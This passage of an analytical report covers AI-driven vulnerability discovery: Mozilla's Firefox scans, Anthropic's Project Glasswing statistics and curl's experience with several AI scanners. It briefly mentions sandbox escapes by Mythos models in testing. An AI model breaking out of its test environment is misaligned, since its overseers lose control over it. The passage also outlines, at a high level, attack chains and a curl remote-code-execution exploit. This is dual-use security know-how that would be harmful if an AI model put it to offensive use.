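| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mozilla | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | at least 81 | 81 |

These results are not a fair basis for ranking the models, because each model worked under different conditions. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* notes that Mythos produced more than twelve times as many findings as Opus 4.6. But Mozilla's engineers had also built a better harness by then, and they knew their own code. GPT-6 Cyber searched a browser that Mozilla had been scanning with strong models for months, so most of the easier flaws were gone. It still found 81 serious ones, more than Mozilla fixed in all of 2025, which is remarkable, though some of them may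 have been in code written since April.

### Greater skill or more searching?

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla calls Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. It says it has found no type or complexity of flaw that people can find and the model can't, and hasn't seen a single flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, doubts that future models will discover entirely new kinds of flaw, SecurityWeek reports. He reasons that people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could understand it, which limits how strange its flaws can be. Some press coverage went further than Mozilla and put the model beyond human ability. 林 (2026) does so outright in the headline of *人工智慧揪出Firefox數百漏洞*, and mentions flaws that top researchers had failed to notice.

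If Mozilla is right, models differ from elite researchers mainly in how many flaws they can find. Suppose an elite researcher needs two weeks to find one high-severity flaw in Firefox. The 180 from Mythos would then take one researcher 360 weeks, or nearly eight working years. Two weeks is only a guess, but at any plausible rate, no browser maker could have hired enough of these researchers on short notice, because there aren't many of them. To find far more flaws, models would only need to be about as good as these researchers and available in large numbers.

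Running many copies of a model matters a great deal, but only once the model is skilled enough. If Mozilla had run thousands of copies of GPT-4, it would have received thousands of bad reports. Better harnesses explain part of the change since then, but Mozilla also found that a stronger model in the same pipeline was better at finding flaws, building test cases and explaining what was wrong. HoF-Bench showed that repeated runs of one model tend to find the same flaws, so running a weaker model for longer probably wouldn't have produced the same list.

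Models also have the advantage of broad knowledge. The published flaws involve table layout, DNS, memory management and the boundary between processes. For each flaw there is probably "an elite human researcher" who could have found it, but hardly anyone knows all of those areas well enough to find them all.

Mozilla's engineers are unusually well qualified to make this judgement because they have spent years studying the work of the best outside researchers, but they made it after seeing the answers. Once a small test case shows that a table cell overflows at 65,536 rows, the mistake looks obvious, which reveals little about whether anyone would have thought of it. The engineers can say with confidence that they understood every flaw well enough to fix it. That is good evidence that Mythos did not find something incomprehensible, but weaker evidence that a person would have found the flaws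 unaided.

The claim that the model can find anything people can is harder to support. An advisory from later in the year by Mozilla (2026) credits named outsiders with finding high-severity flaws, including a use-after-free in the accessibility code and a boundary error in the graphics code. These and the 81 from OpenAI show that Mozilla's scans had left serious flaws undiscovered, but not that the model was incapable of finding them. The use-after-free and the boundary error are familiar types of flaw, Mozilla was directing its scans at selected files and functions, and the outsiders may have used models themselves. Mozilla acknowledged in May that flaws remained, which is somewhat at odds with its announcement a few weeks earlier that defenders could "finally find them all".

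For a better test, Mozilla could run its pipeline on the version of Firefox that still contained the flaws from April's 41 outside reports and count how many Mythos Preview found. It could also give experienced researchers some of the files in which Mythos found flaws, with the same one-sentence instruction and a fixed number of days, to see whether they find those flaws too.

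## Project Glasswing: scanning a thousand open-source projects

Mozilla had more than 100 people to help fix what the models found, but many widely used programs have only a few volunteers or none. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began on April 7, 2026, brought the same model to these projects and to large companies.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Instead, it gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could search their own code first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the early partners. By May there were about 50 partners. Meanwhile, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

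The partners' results are impressive but hard to assess. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. This is one of the programme's few direct comparisons with people, but Anthropic gives no figure for either rate. The open-source scan is much better documented.

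### How the scan worked

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that interprets data from the internet or checks users' identities gets a 5. In the photo viewer, the file that reads captions would rate near the top.

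The researchers then start a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated files. Assigning different files keeps hundreds of agents from reporting the same flaw. Each agent either reports a flaw with a proof of concept or states that it found nothing. The researchers then give each report to another copy of the model and ask it to confirm that the flaw is "real and interesting". This step is meant to filter out real flaws that would affect almost nobody.

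About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash the machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is a better measure of the cost. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost up to $500 on average before human review.

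People take over at this point. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to reproduce the findings and reassess their severity. Once they confirm a flaw, someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers.

### What the May figures can support

By May 22, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 issues and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical.

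The model was usually right that a flaw existed but less reliable about its severity. Of the 1,587 real flaws, 493 (31%) were less serious than the model had estimated. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. That figure was a poor predictor of the later results, though the two sets may have contained different mixes of flaws.

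Anthropic multiplied the 62.4% by all 6,202 findings and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. That calculation treats the 1,752 assessed findings as typical of the rest, but Anthropic doesn't describe them as a random sample. Its policy of sending the most severe findings to human reviewers first explains why the reviewers concentrated on the 6,202, but not how anyone chose the 1,752 from among them.

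If the choice had been random, chance would shift the 62.4% by only about two points in either direction. A skewed choice could matter far more. Suppose the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, and the confirmation rate for the other 4,450 is half as high:

1,094 + (4,450 × 0.312) ≈ 2,480

The true number could also be higher than Anthropic's estimate, for example if the reviewers started with the best-tested projects, where real flaws are rarer. Even the 1,094 confirmed serious flaws are a very large number. But the sample shows what share of the checked findings were real, and supports only a loose estimate for the others. It provides no evidence about the 16,817 findings the model rated medium or low, or about how many flaws the model missed.

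### From found to patched

Only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported by May had been patched. The number was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before the details become public. Anthropic may also have missed some fixes that projects released without an advisory. But several maintainers told the company they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

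More recent totals come from a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2. They cover every severity level and include findings from other Claude models, so they aren't directly comparable with the May figures.

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reported by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
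| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The share of findings that reviewers judged real had risen to 94.2%, but this includes flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because outside input seldom reaches the affected code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

People had reviewed only one finding in six. The company says human review limits the speed of the whole process, and the figures support this. Reviewers had checked 198 reports by early April and about 6,200 more over the next seven months. At that pace, the remaining 31,590 would take nearly three years, even if the models found nothing else.

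There was also a backlog in reporting flaws to maintainers. Of the 6,009 findings that reviewers had judged real, only 1,862 had been sent by the normal route. Some of the other 4,147 may be duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed flaws.

The remaining 3,225 reports, 63% of the total, went to maintainers without an independent check. In May the number was 1,129, and Anthropic explained that it sent unchecked reports when maintainers asked for them. This clears Anthropic's queue faster but leaves maintainers to reject the false alarms. A well-staffed project might prefer to see everything at once, but the extra reports may only add to the backlog of a project with one volunteer.

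Even accurate reports can overwhelm a team. InfoQ (2026) quotes the Linux maintainer Willy Tarreau as saying that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, most of them now correct. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, was holding back several hundred more crashes from the maintainers until he had time to check them.

Patching goes faster when the people who run the scan also own the code, because they don't need to persuade outside maintainers or wait for volunteers. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for companies, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those patches were correct. This matters because many patches in Team Atlanta's test passed every automatic check but were still wrong.

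Outsiders can't inspect most of the open-source findings either, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. For now, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from its details. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody changed them, though this doesn't show that the finding was correct. By November the list of hashes had 7,349 entries.

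### Recognising a flaw and discovering one

After the April announcement, security researchers debated how much of this depended on Mythos Preview. AISLE, the company whose analyser supplied the flaws in HoF-Bench, gave eight other models hints and the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had published. All eight recognised a buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully explained the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Many commentators took the test as proof that cheap models could do what Mythos did.

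The OpenBSD flaw illustrates how useful the hints were. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. This omission is usually harmless by itself, but the code also compared positions in a way that fails when they are about two billion apart. A start position that far away would count as both before the gap and after everything received so far, which should be impossible. The code would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to it, and crash.

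AISLE prompted the models to consider how those comparisons behave when numbers wrap around. This is the step a searcher is least likely to think of, and a model given it only has to check whether the wraparound causes a problem. To discover the flaw on its own, a model has to choose this file from among thousands, notice the missing check, and keep investigating even though the omission looks harmless.

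False alarms increase the difference further. Suppose a program has 5,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A model recognises that flaw 90% of the time, but also reports a flaw in 5% of the sound functions. The model will look excellent if someone tests it only on the flawed function. On the whole program, it will produce about 250 false reports and at most one true one, a precision of about 0.4%.

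Semgrep measured how much the narrowing helps by testing five models on the same two flaws. Each model had eight attempts per flaw with the whole file and eight with only the function that contained the flaw. With the whole OpenBSD file, only one of the forty attempts put the right function first and explained part of the cause. With the function alone, Claude Opus 4.6 explained the flaw completely once and got two of its three parts in the other seven attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it all eight times. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek once described every part of the flaw but concluded that the code was safe.

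The FreeBSD flaw was easier to find. GPT-5.4 identified the right function and the mechanism in two of eight attempts when given the whole file, and both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did so every time when given only the function. Semgrep's headline result, that no model found either flaw without extremely revealing hints, therefore fits the OpenBSD flaw better.

Eight attempts are also very few for this kind of search. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, although it spread them over many files. If a model has a 2% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will miss the flaw in all eight about 85% of the time:

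(1 − 0.02)^8 ≈ 0.85

Semgrep's test can't rule out that a cheap model would have succeeded eventually, and it doesn't show what a better harness could do. AISLE later found the FreeBSD flaw again with cheaper models by first narrowing the search automatically. In August, APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published a similar argument by the developer of a harness called IronCurtain. He reported reproducing the frontier findings with ordinary commercial models and credited the harness.

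This is plausible, because a harness can test each suspected flaw and discard the ones that fail. In the example above, a check that removes 99% of the false alarms would leave two or three instead of 250. But someone trying to reproduce a published flaw already knows what the model should find, and can keep adjusting the harness until the model finds it. A long list of new flaws found by cheap models, along with the number of false reports, would be better evidence.

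Comparing different models in the same harness is more informative. Carlini and colleagues gave several models one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the lowest two levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets, and Opus 4.6 reached it on none. When the researchers repeated their earlier Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two.

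Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, but the results suggest that both sides were partly right. Older models could already find a good share of the flaws, so the advantage in discovery was perhaps twofold. The advantage in building exploits, which AISLE hadn't tested, was far larger. The sceptics also cited curl, where a Mythos scan led to only one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity.

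Newer models have since overtaken all of those in this argument. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the November version is better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of Anthropic's closed test environment. The lower risk of escape matters to anyone who leaves hundreds of agents running overnight with instructions to look for ways past a program's defences.

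### Five attack chains

By the autumn Anthropic was also using a research model that it has not released or named. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that the model built in the laboratory. The company calls them chains because the more elaborate ones combine several flaws, each of which gets past a different defence. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) sets out what each attack allowed and when the makers fixed it:

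| Software | What an attacker could do | What the attack required | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Run programs on the victim's computer | One visit to a web page, on a Mac | October 20 |
| Safari | Read data from other sites where the victim was signed in, such as email | One visit to a web page | June 29 |
| Android | Copy photos and other data from a locked phone | Possession of the phone | Fixed, according to Anthropic |
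| Windows | Crash a server and keep it down | A server that accepts a newer type of web connection | April |
| Linux | Take full control of a server without logging in | A server that uses a less common networking feature | October 15 |

The Chrome attack needed four separate flaws to get from V8 to outside the browser's sandbox. Most of Opus 4.6's Firefox findings, by contrast, were short crash reports. Anthropic says that only a few specialist teams could previously do work like the Chrome attack. The model also found many other flaws in Chrome. By October 20, Google had fixed 62 flaws that Anthropic reported, all of them high or critical, including 13 sandbox escapes. Google's two automatic searches had been running on V8's new code for months by then, though most of Chrome lies outside V8.

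How much people helped is less clear. Anthropic writes that the work took initial prompting and "little human involvement", but The Hacker News points out that it doesn't say what a person did at each step. Google's release notes credit some of the Chrome fixes to the researcher Xinyang Ge, "assisted by Claude". That might just be a convention, since release notes normally credit people. Still, even a small contribution can be decisive. When Bajaj and colleagues' agent was stuck on a Linux flaw, the expert helped it, and a brief summary could fairly have described that as little human involvement too.

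### An 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

Firmware is the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Most servers use firmware based on EDK II, an open-source project. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of EDK II that lets a machine boot over a network. Companies often boot machines this way when they set up many servers at once. An attacker on the network could crash a server while it was booting, or run a program on it before the operating system and its defences were active.

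The maintainers of EDK II rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10, a score that reflects the damage an attack could do more than how easy it would be. An attacker has to reach the machine during the short period when it is starting over the network and, to do more than crash it, has to know its firmware version. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's engineers also used the flaw in a laboratory to get past Secure Boot, which should stop a computer from loading an unapproved operating system.

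Google found the flaw first, in May, with a harness built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer saw the result, the harness compared candidate findings, removed duplicates and checked whether an attacker could reach the code. Google's team then built the demonstration. Anthropic's unreleased model found the same flaw in early September from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, tests, versions of the fix for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers verified the fix before sending it to the maintainers.

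This case is better evidence than most old flaws because people had certainly examined the code before. According to Anthropic, maintainers had revised it four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*). In January 2024, researchers had also published nine flaws in the same package, in code for a newer version of the internet's addressing system. A 2010 change had copied the faulty calculation into that code, so the researchers probably came close to it.

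The package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 the project had put it at the top of its list of unmaintained code, so the models were not competing with an experienced team. The finding does show that models can do useful work on code that nobody else is working on. Two companies' models found the same flaw within four months of each other, after 18 years in which apparently nobody had reported it, so an attacker with a similar model might have found it too.

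A fix now exists, but Anthropic expects it could take months to reach the machines in use. Each hardware maker has to build and release new firmware for its own machines, and the owners then have to install it, which a scanning model can do little to speed up.

### How serious are the flaws that AI finds?

The flaws vary greatly in how dangerous they are, and how long a flaw went unnoticed is a poor guide to its danger. Mythos Preview found a serious one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge certificates and set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to the victim's device. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, for 16 years. Fuzzers had tested that code for years without finding it, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack.

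Kovacs reports that in Google's September analysis, AI-found flaws more often let attackers run code on other people's machines. This is probably partly because of what people ask the models to look for. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors such as buffer overflows, partly because important programs are written in languages that permit them and partly because a sanitizer can confirm them automatically. About two-thirds of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard are for memory errors, which often let an attacker run code. The same models might find less severe flaws if researchers mostly used them on web applications.

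Another way to judge how serious flaws are is to check whether attackers use them. VulnCheck, a company that tracks this, examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. By the middle of 2026, it had confirmed attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3% (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). The rate for all vulnerabilities in that period was about the same. However, 14 cases are too few to show whether the two rates differ modestly, since the underlying rate for flaws found with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

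VulnCheck also counted 126 published CVEs from Project Glasswing. Attackers had exploited one of them. Poireault compares the 126 CVEs with the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic had announced. The comparison makes the programme look less productive than it was, because most of the findings were still waiting for a reviewer, a maintainer or the end of a disclosure period. By November there were 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, with some flaws appearing in both lists.

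Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who did the count, thinks AI is so far helping defenders more than attackers. His data fit that view, but they would also fit if AI were helping attackers in ways the count misses. Nobody can count attacks that victims haven't noticed, and attackers don't report the flaws they find with a model. VulnCheck did find that attackers were exploiting published flaws sooner, with the median time from a CVE's publication to confirmed exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

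## curl: one expert team judges the reports of several AI tools

curl's maintainers judge findings themselves, whereas hired firms judged most of the checked findings in Project Glasswing. Several companies have run AI tools on curl's code, so the same small group of experts has judged all their results. curl's disclosure policy also commits the team to publishing every report, valid or not, after dealing with it.

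curl has more than 20 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. It consists of about 176,000 lines of C, and programmers have written the average line about four times over. Fuzzers have run on it for years.

Six people assessed curl's security reports in October 2026, one fewer than a year earlier. Stenberg (2026) describes his colleagues' experience in *The 2026 curl team*. Dan Fandrich first contributed 22 years ago. Max Dymond has worked on the project for over nine years and did much of the work on its fuzzers. Stefan Eissing joined only five years ago, but more lines of the current code are attributed to him than to anyone else. Nobody is paid for being on the team. Few people are better qualified to decide whether a flaw in curl is real, but this isn't a controlled experiment, because the team members know who sent each report and became stricter during the autumn.

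### From invented crashes to accurate reports

Stenberg's October slides include an example of the worthless reports that the team used to receive. The sender described a crash in a function that curl doesn't contain and included a made-up debugger session as evidence. curl was paying bounties then, so anyone could submit a report that a model had made up and hope for a reward, and a maintainer had to work out that it was false.

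Stenberg ended the bounties in February 2026 and left HackerOne, the website where researchers had reported flaws privately. He later returned to HackerOne because it handles reports better than GitHub does, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that most reports are now accurate but far too long. Ending the bounties removed one motive for sending worthless reports, but the models were improving at about the same time, so it's hard to tell which made more difference.

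Stenberg also notes that the team had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written or researched with some help from AI. There are therefore no recent reports by people working without AI to use as a baseline.

### Five claims from Mythos

Anthropic offered the curl project access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. After weeks of delay, Stenberg agreed to let someone else run the scan and send him the results. The report arrived on May 6 and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

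*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the curl team spent several hours reviewing the five reported vulnerabilities. One was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The report also covered bugs that the model had not classified as vulnerabilities. In all, it clearly explained about twenty bugs, with hardly any false positives.

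Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He had seen no evidence that this set-up found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. But he considers AI analysers in general far better than any traditional code analyser. They detect when code contradicts the comment above it, and they can check code for systems on which the team can't run its usual tools. They also use knowledge of other libraries and of the protocols that curl implements.

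The scan was a limited test of the model. AISLE's analyser, Codex Security and Zeropath had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier flaws were gone. The method was also fairly light. Sub-agents read files in parallel, and the main session then checked each suspected flaw by rereading the source. The report's note on methods doesn't mention running curl on a test input, whereas the agents in Anthropic's own search of OpenBSD could test the flaws they suspected.

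The scan still missed a good deal. The June release that fixed the one Mythos vulnerability came with 18 CVEs, a record for curl at the time, according to AISLE (2026). The team may have known about some of them before the scan. But OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-10536* (2026) describes one of that day's CVEs as a use-after-free in the code for HTTP/2, a protocol for loading web content. The Mythos scan had covered HTTP/2 and found no memory-safety flaws. curl normally releases a new version every eight weeks, so the flaw was very probably already in the code that the model scanned seven weeks earlier.

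### Empty lists in August, then 29 reports

On August 24, nine days before the next release, Stenberg posted that only three CVEs were waiting for publication. Mythos could find nothing more, and the lists from Codex Security and Zeropath were empty. AISLE then ran its own system on curl. The next day Stenberg posted the score as Mythos 0, AISLE 29.

The curl team had not yet reviewed the 29 reports. Within days it accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. One of the six involved a tab character that let a cookie bypass a security restriction. AISLE reports that the team judged one of the other 23 a false positive and the rest valid minor bugs.

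Fort, who works for AISLE, points out that the empty results were public before his company's search began. This strengthens the comparison, because AISLE couldn't pick a weak competitor after seeing its own findings. AISLE had also been scanning curl for months, so the flaws it could find most easily were already gone too.

But Fort's "six to zero" is a poor basis for comparing the models involved. Neither he nor Stenberg reported how much computing each company used, how many times each tool searched the code, or which model AISLE used. AISLE also might not have published its result if it had found nothing. Different tools often find different flaws, as Echo's test of three models showed, so one tool finding nothing is weak evidence that code has no flaws. By August 28 the number of pending CVEs had risen from three to ten, so at least one of the new ones came from neither AISLE nor the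 tools that had found nothing.

### AISLE's engineers and their 35 CVEs

In October curl published AISLE's report on the project's fifth official audit by outsiders. Stenberg (2026) writes in *A curl audit by Aisle* that AISLE had found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person. The pace had picked up sharply, since AISLE counted only 17 in September.

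Stenberg gives much of the credit to people. He praises accurate findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans", and AISLE quotes him as saying that its engineers listened to the project and adjusted to what it wanted. The engineers also wrote several dozen of the changes that curl merged. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026*, reports that one of these engineers, Joshua Rogers, was the fourth most frequent author of changes to curl in 2026.

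The same newsletter describes a list of 160 other bugs that AISLE had found while looking for vulnerabilities. AISLE sent them separately and stated that they were not vulnerabilities, so the maintainers could choose which to fix and when. AISLE's staff or its tool had already done the sorting that usually takes up the maintainers' time. Most of the bugs were real, the explanations were good, and many came with patches.

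Different conditions can easily explain why Stenberg praised AISLE but was sceptical about Mythos. AISLE's engineers worked on curl for a year and learned from the team's reactions, while a third party ran a single Mythos scan. AISLE's record is therefore good evidence that a specialised tool works well when used by engineers who know the project, but we can't tell from it how many of the 35 vulnerabilities the analyser would have found and correctly labelled without those engineers.

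### Forty-five claims in one email

OSS Scanner is Anthropic's service for repeatedly scanning important open-source projects, modelled on Google's OSS-Fuzz. At the end of October, Dymond applied for curl to join. On November 5 the team received an automated email listing 45 security vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low, and 23 ordinary bugs. The team hadn't yet examined the ordinary bugs when Stenberg (2026) described the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

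The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one that Anthropic had rated medium. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last claim was wrong because curl already behaved correctly, and the proposed change would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about.

The success rate depends on what counts as a success:

vulnerabilities only: 5 / 45 ≈ 11%

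all real bugs: (5 + 36) / 45 ≈ 91%

The 91% is close to the rates of over 90% at which reviewers confirmed Project Glasswing's findings across many projects. It measures whether the model understood what the code does better than the 11%, because the 11% also depends on whether the model understood what an attacker could gain and on what the team counts as a security flaw.

The difference matters to the maintainers mostly because it affects their workload. If each report takes three hours to assess, the 45 would take 135 hours, or 27 hours per confirmed vulnerability but only 3.3 per real bug. When the team accepts that a bug is a vulnerability, someone also has to write an advisory, register a CVE and adapt the fix for older versions that curl still supports.

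The 11% also depends on the team's standards. The team had begun to reject problems that seemed too unlikely to matter, including some it would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted more of the same 45 reports in the spring.

Set side by side, the three tests look like this:

| Test | Claims | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither | Share that were vulnerabilities | Share that were real bugs |
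|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% | 40% |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | 22 | 1 | 21% | 97% |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 91% |

The 40% for Mythos comes from only five claims and leaves out the bugs that the model had correctly labelled as ordinary. The split for AISLE comes from the company itself. The samples are too small to show a real difference between 11% and 21%. Still, most of the August and November findings were real bugs and only a minority were vulnerabilities, much as Mozilla found with its first 112 reports from Anthropic.

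Earlier in 2026, about 43% of ordinary reports to curl described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, compared with 80% of the OSS Scanner claims. AI had a part in nearly all of the ordinary reports too, so the comparison is mainly between people who choose which of a model's findings to send and a service that sends them all. The gap may be due partly to that selection and partly to the team's stricter standard.

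### Long reports, good proofs and patchy patches

Stenberg's main complaint about the writing in AI-written reports is that they are too long. They often run to hundreds of lines, even when the flaw is simple, and repeat the same points several times. He thinks human reports are still clearly better in this respect. In a good report, a person explains the problem briefly in an opening paragraph and attaches the full analysis below. curl now asks reporters to write in their own voice and not to paste in long AI explanations.

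He complains about the reports' length more than their clarity or accuracy. He thought the bugs in both the May report and AISLE's list of 160 were very well explained. But a maintainer has to read all of a long report before ruling it out, because the one condition that makes the flaw harmless could be anywhere in it.

Reproducers, or proofs of concept, have become much better. Each OSS Scanner finding came with one, and Stenberg sees good ones as a general trend. Building a reproducer used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job, and now it often takes a prompt or two. A reproducer shows whether something goes wrong, but not whether anyone would ever use curl that way.

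Many of the disputes over reports are about that second question. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complains about strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. In other cases the fault would occur every time, so a developer would notice it at once and never ship the program. A model can generate strange combinations of options almost without limit, each with a working test.

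Overrating severity on curl therefore mostly meant calling a bug a vulnerability. The scanner rated none of its 45 claims high or critical, and the team lowered the only medium rating. The scanner still erred toward overstatement, since 40 of the 45 claims turned out to be less serious than a low-severity vulnerability, if they were problems at all. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a flaw.

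People disagree about severity as well. The HTTP/2 flaw that curl published in June is rated 9.8 out of 10, or critical, under CVSS, a widely used scoring formula. The makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, rate it low. To trigger it, an application has to arrange its transfers in a particular hierarchy, reset one of them and then close it. The curl team doesn't use CVSS because it thinks the formula often gives the wrong answer. Under its own policy, the team takes everything into account, including timing, platform and how rare the options are, and reserves "low" for flaws that are truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger. That takes judgement, so a model could reasonably give a different rating without having misread the code.

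Patches were the least dependable part of the reports. Several of the November findings included one, and a few of those were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. In May, Stenberg had also found that the patches AI tools offered were usually incomplete. In his slides, he says that AI reports rarely contain fixes. That doesn't match AISLE's many patches, but it may well be true of the average report from a stranger.

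Better sorting of reports would save the team more time than better patches, because the maintainers can usually fix a problem quickly once they understand it. Still, OSS Scanner's 41 real bugs gave the maintainers a lot to fix, and 11 remained open on November 18.

### The most serious flaw in years

Two months earlier, on September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic had sent the report that impressed the team most. It described a flaw, now CVE-2026-92392, that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file with curl. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. According to Stenberg, curl had published only two other high-severity CVEs since 2021.

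HTTP/2 lets several transfers share one connection, and curl keeps a record in memory for each of them. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, explains how an attack would work:

1. The server pauses an upload, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
2. The application releases the record of that transfer, while curl wrongly keeps a pointer to it.
3. As curl closes down, it sends the server a request that gives away where things are in its memory.
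4. curl stores the server's answer in the very space that the old record occupied.
5. curl follows the old pointer, finds an address that the server has just supplied, and runs the code there.

The team rated the flaw high rather than critical because many conditions must be met for an attack to succeed. The upload must be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker must know the victim's processor type, and the memory layout differs between Linux versions. The attacker also has only about 23 bytes to work with, and a crash is much more likely than a takeover.

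Stenberg calls the report and its reproducer "awesome". Tong had supplied a complete test environment in which anyone could run the attack. The team could probably confirm the report so quickly because a working attack removes most of the argument about severity that took up so much time in November.

Tong found the flaw with OSS Scanner, the same service that later sent the 45 claims. Stenberg writes that this "presumably" involved Anthropic's models, and he doesn't know how Tong and the scanner divided the work. The model may have found the flaw and built the whole demonstration, or Tong may have picked a promising lead from many dull ones and developed it. Tong and the scanner both deserve credit, so the case can't be counted as a model working alone.

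Tong reported the flaw 13 days after curl 8.22.0 came out, and the team rushed to protect people who were already using curl. The flaw was therefore almost certainly in the code on August 24, when Mythos, Codex Security and Zeropath had nothing left to report and AISLE began its search. AISLE found six minor vulnerabilities but missed the serious one that Tong reported. Tong's was the first curl CVE rated high since 2023, so none of AISLE's 35 has that rating.

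Stenberg's verdict in May was fair about the scan he received, but a poor guide to what Anthropic's tools would find four months later. It isn't clear how much of the change came from a newer model, a better harness or Tong. AISLE still has by far the longer list of findings and the better working relationship with the team. Stenberg took Tong's discovery seriously enough to join OSS Scanner, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, explains. After the 45 mostly trivial claims, he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed at that level.

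### The load on six volunteers

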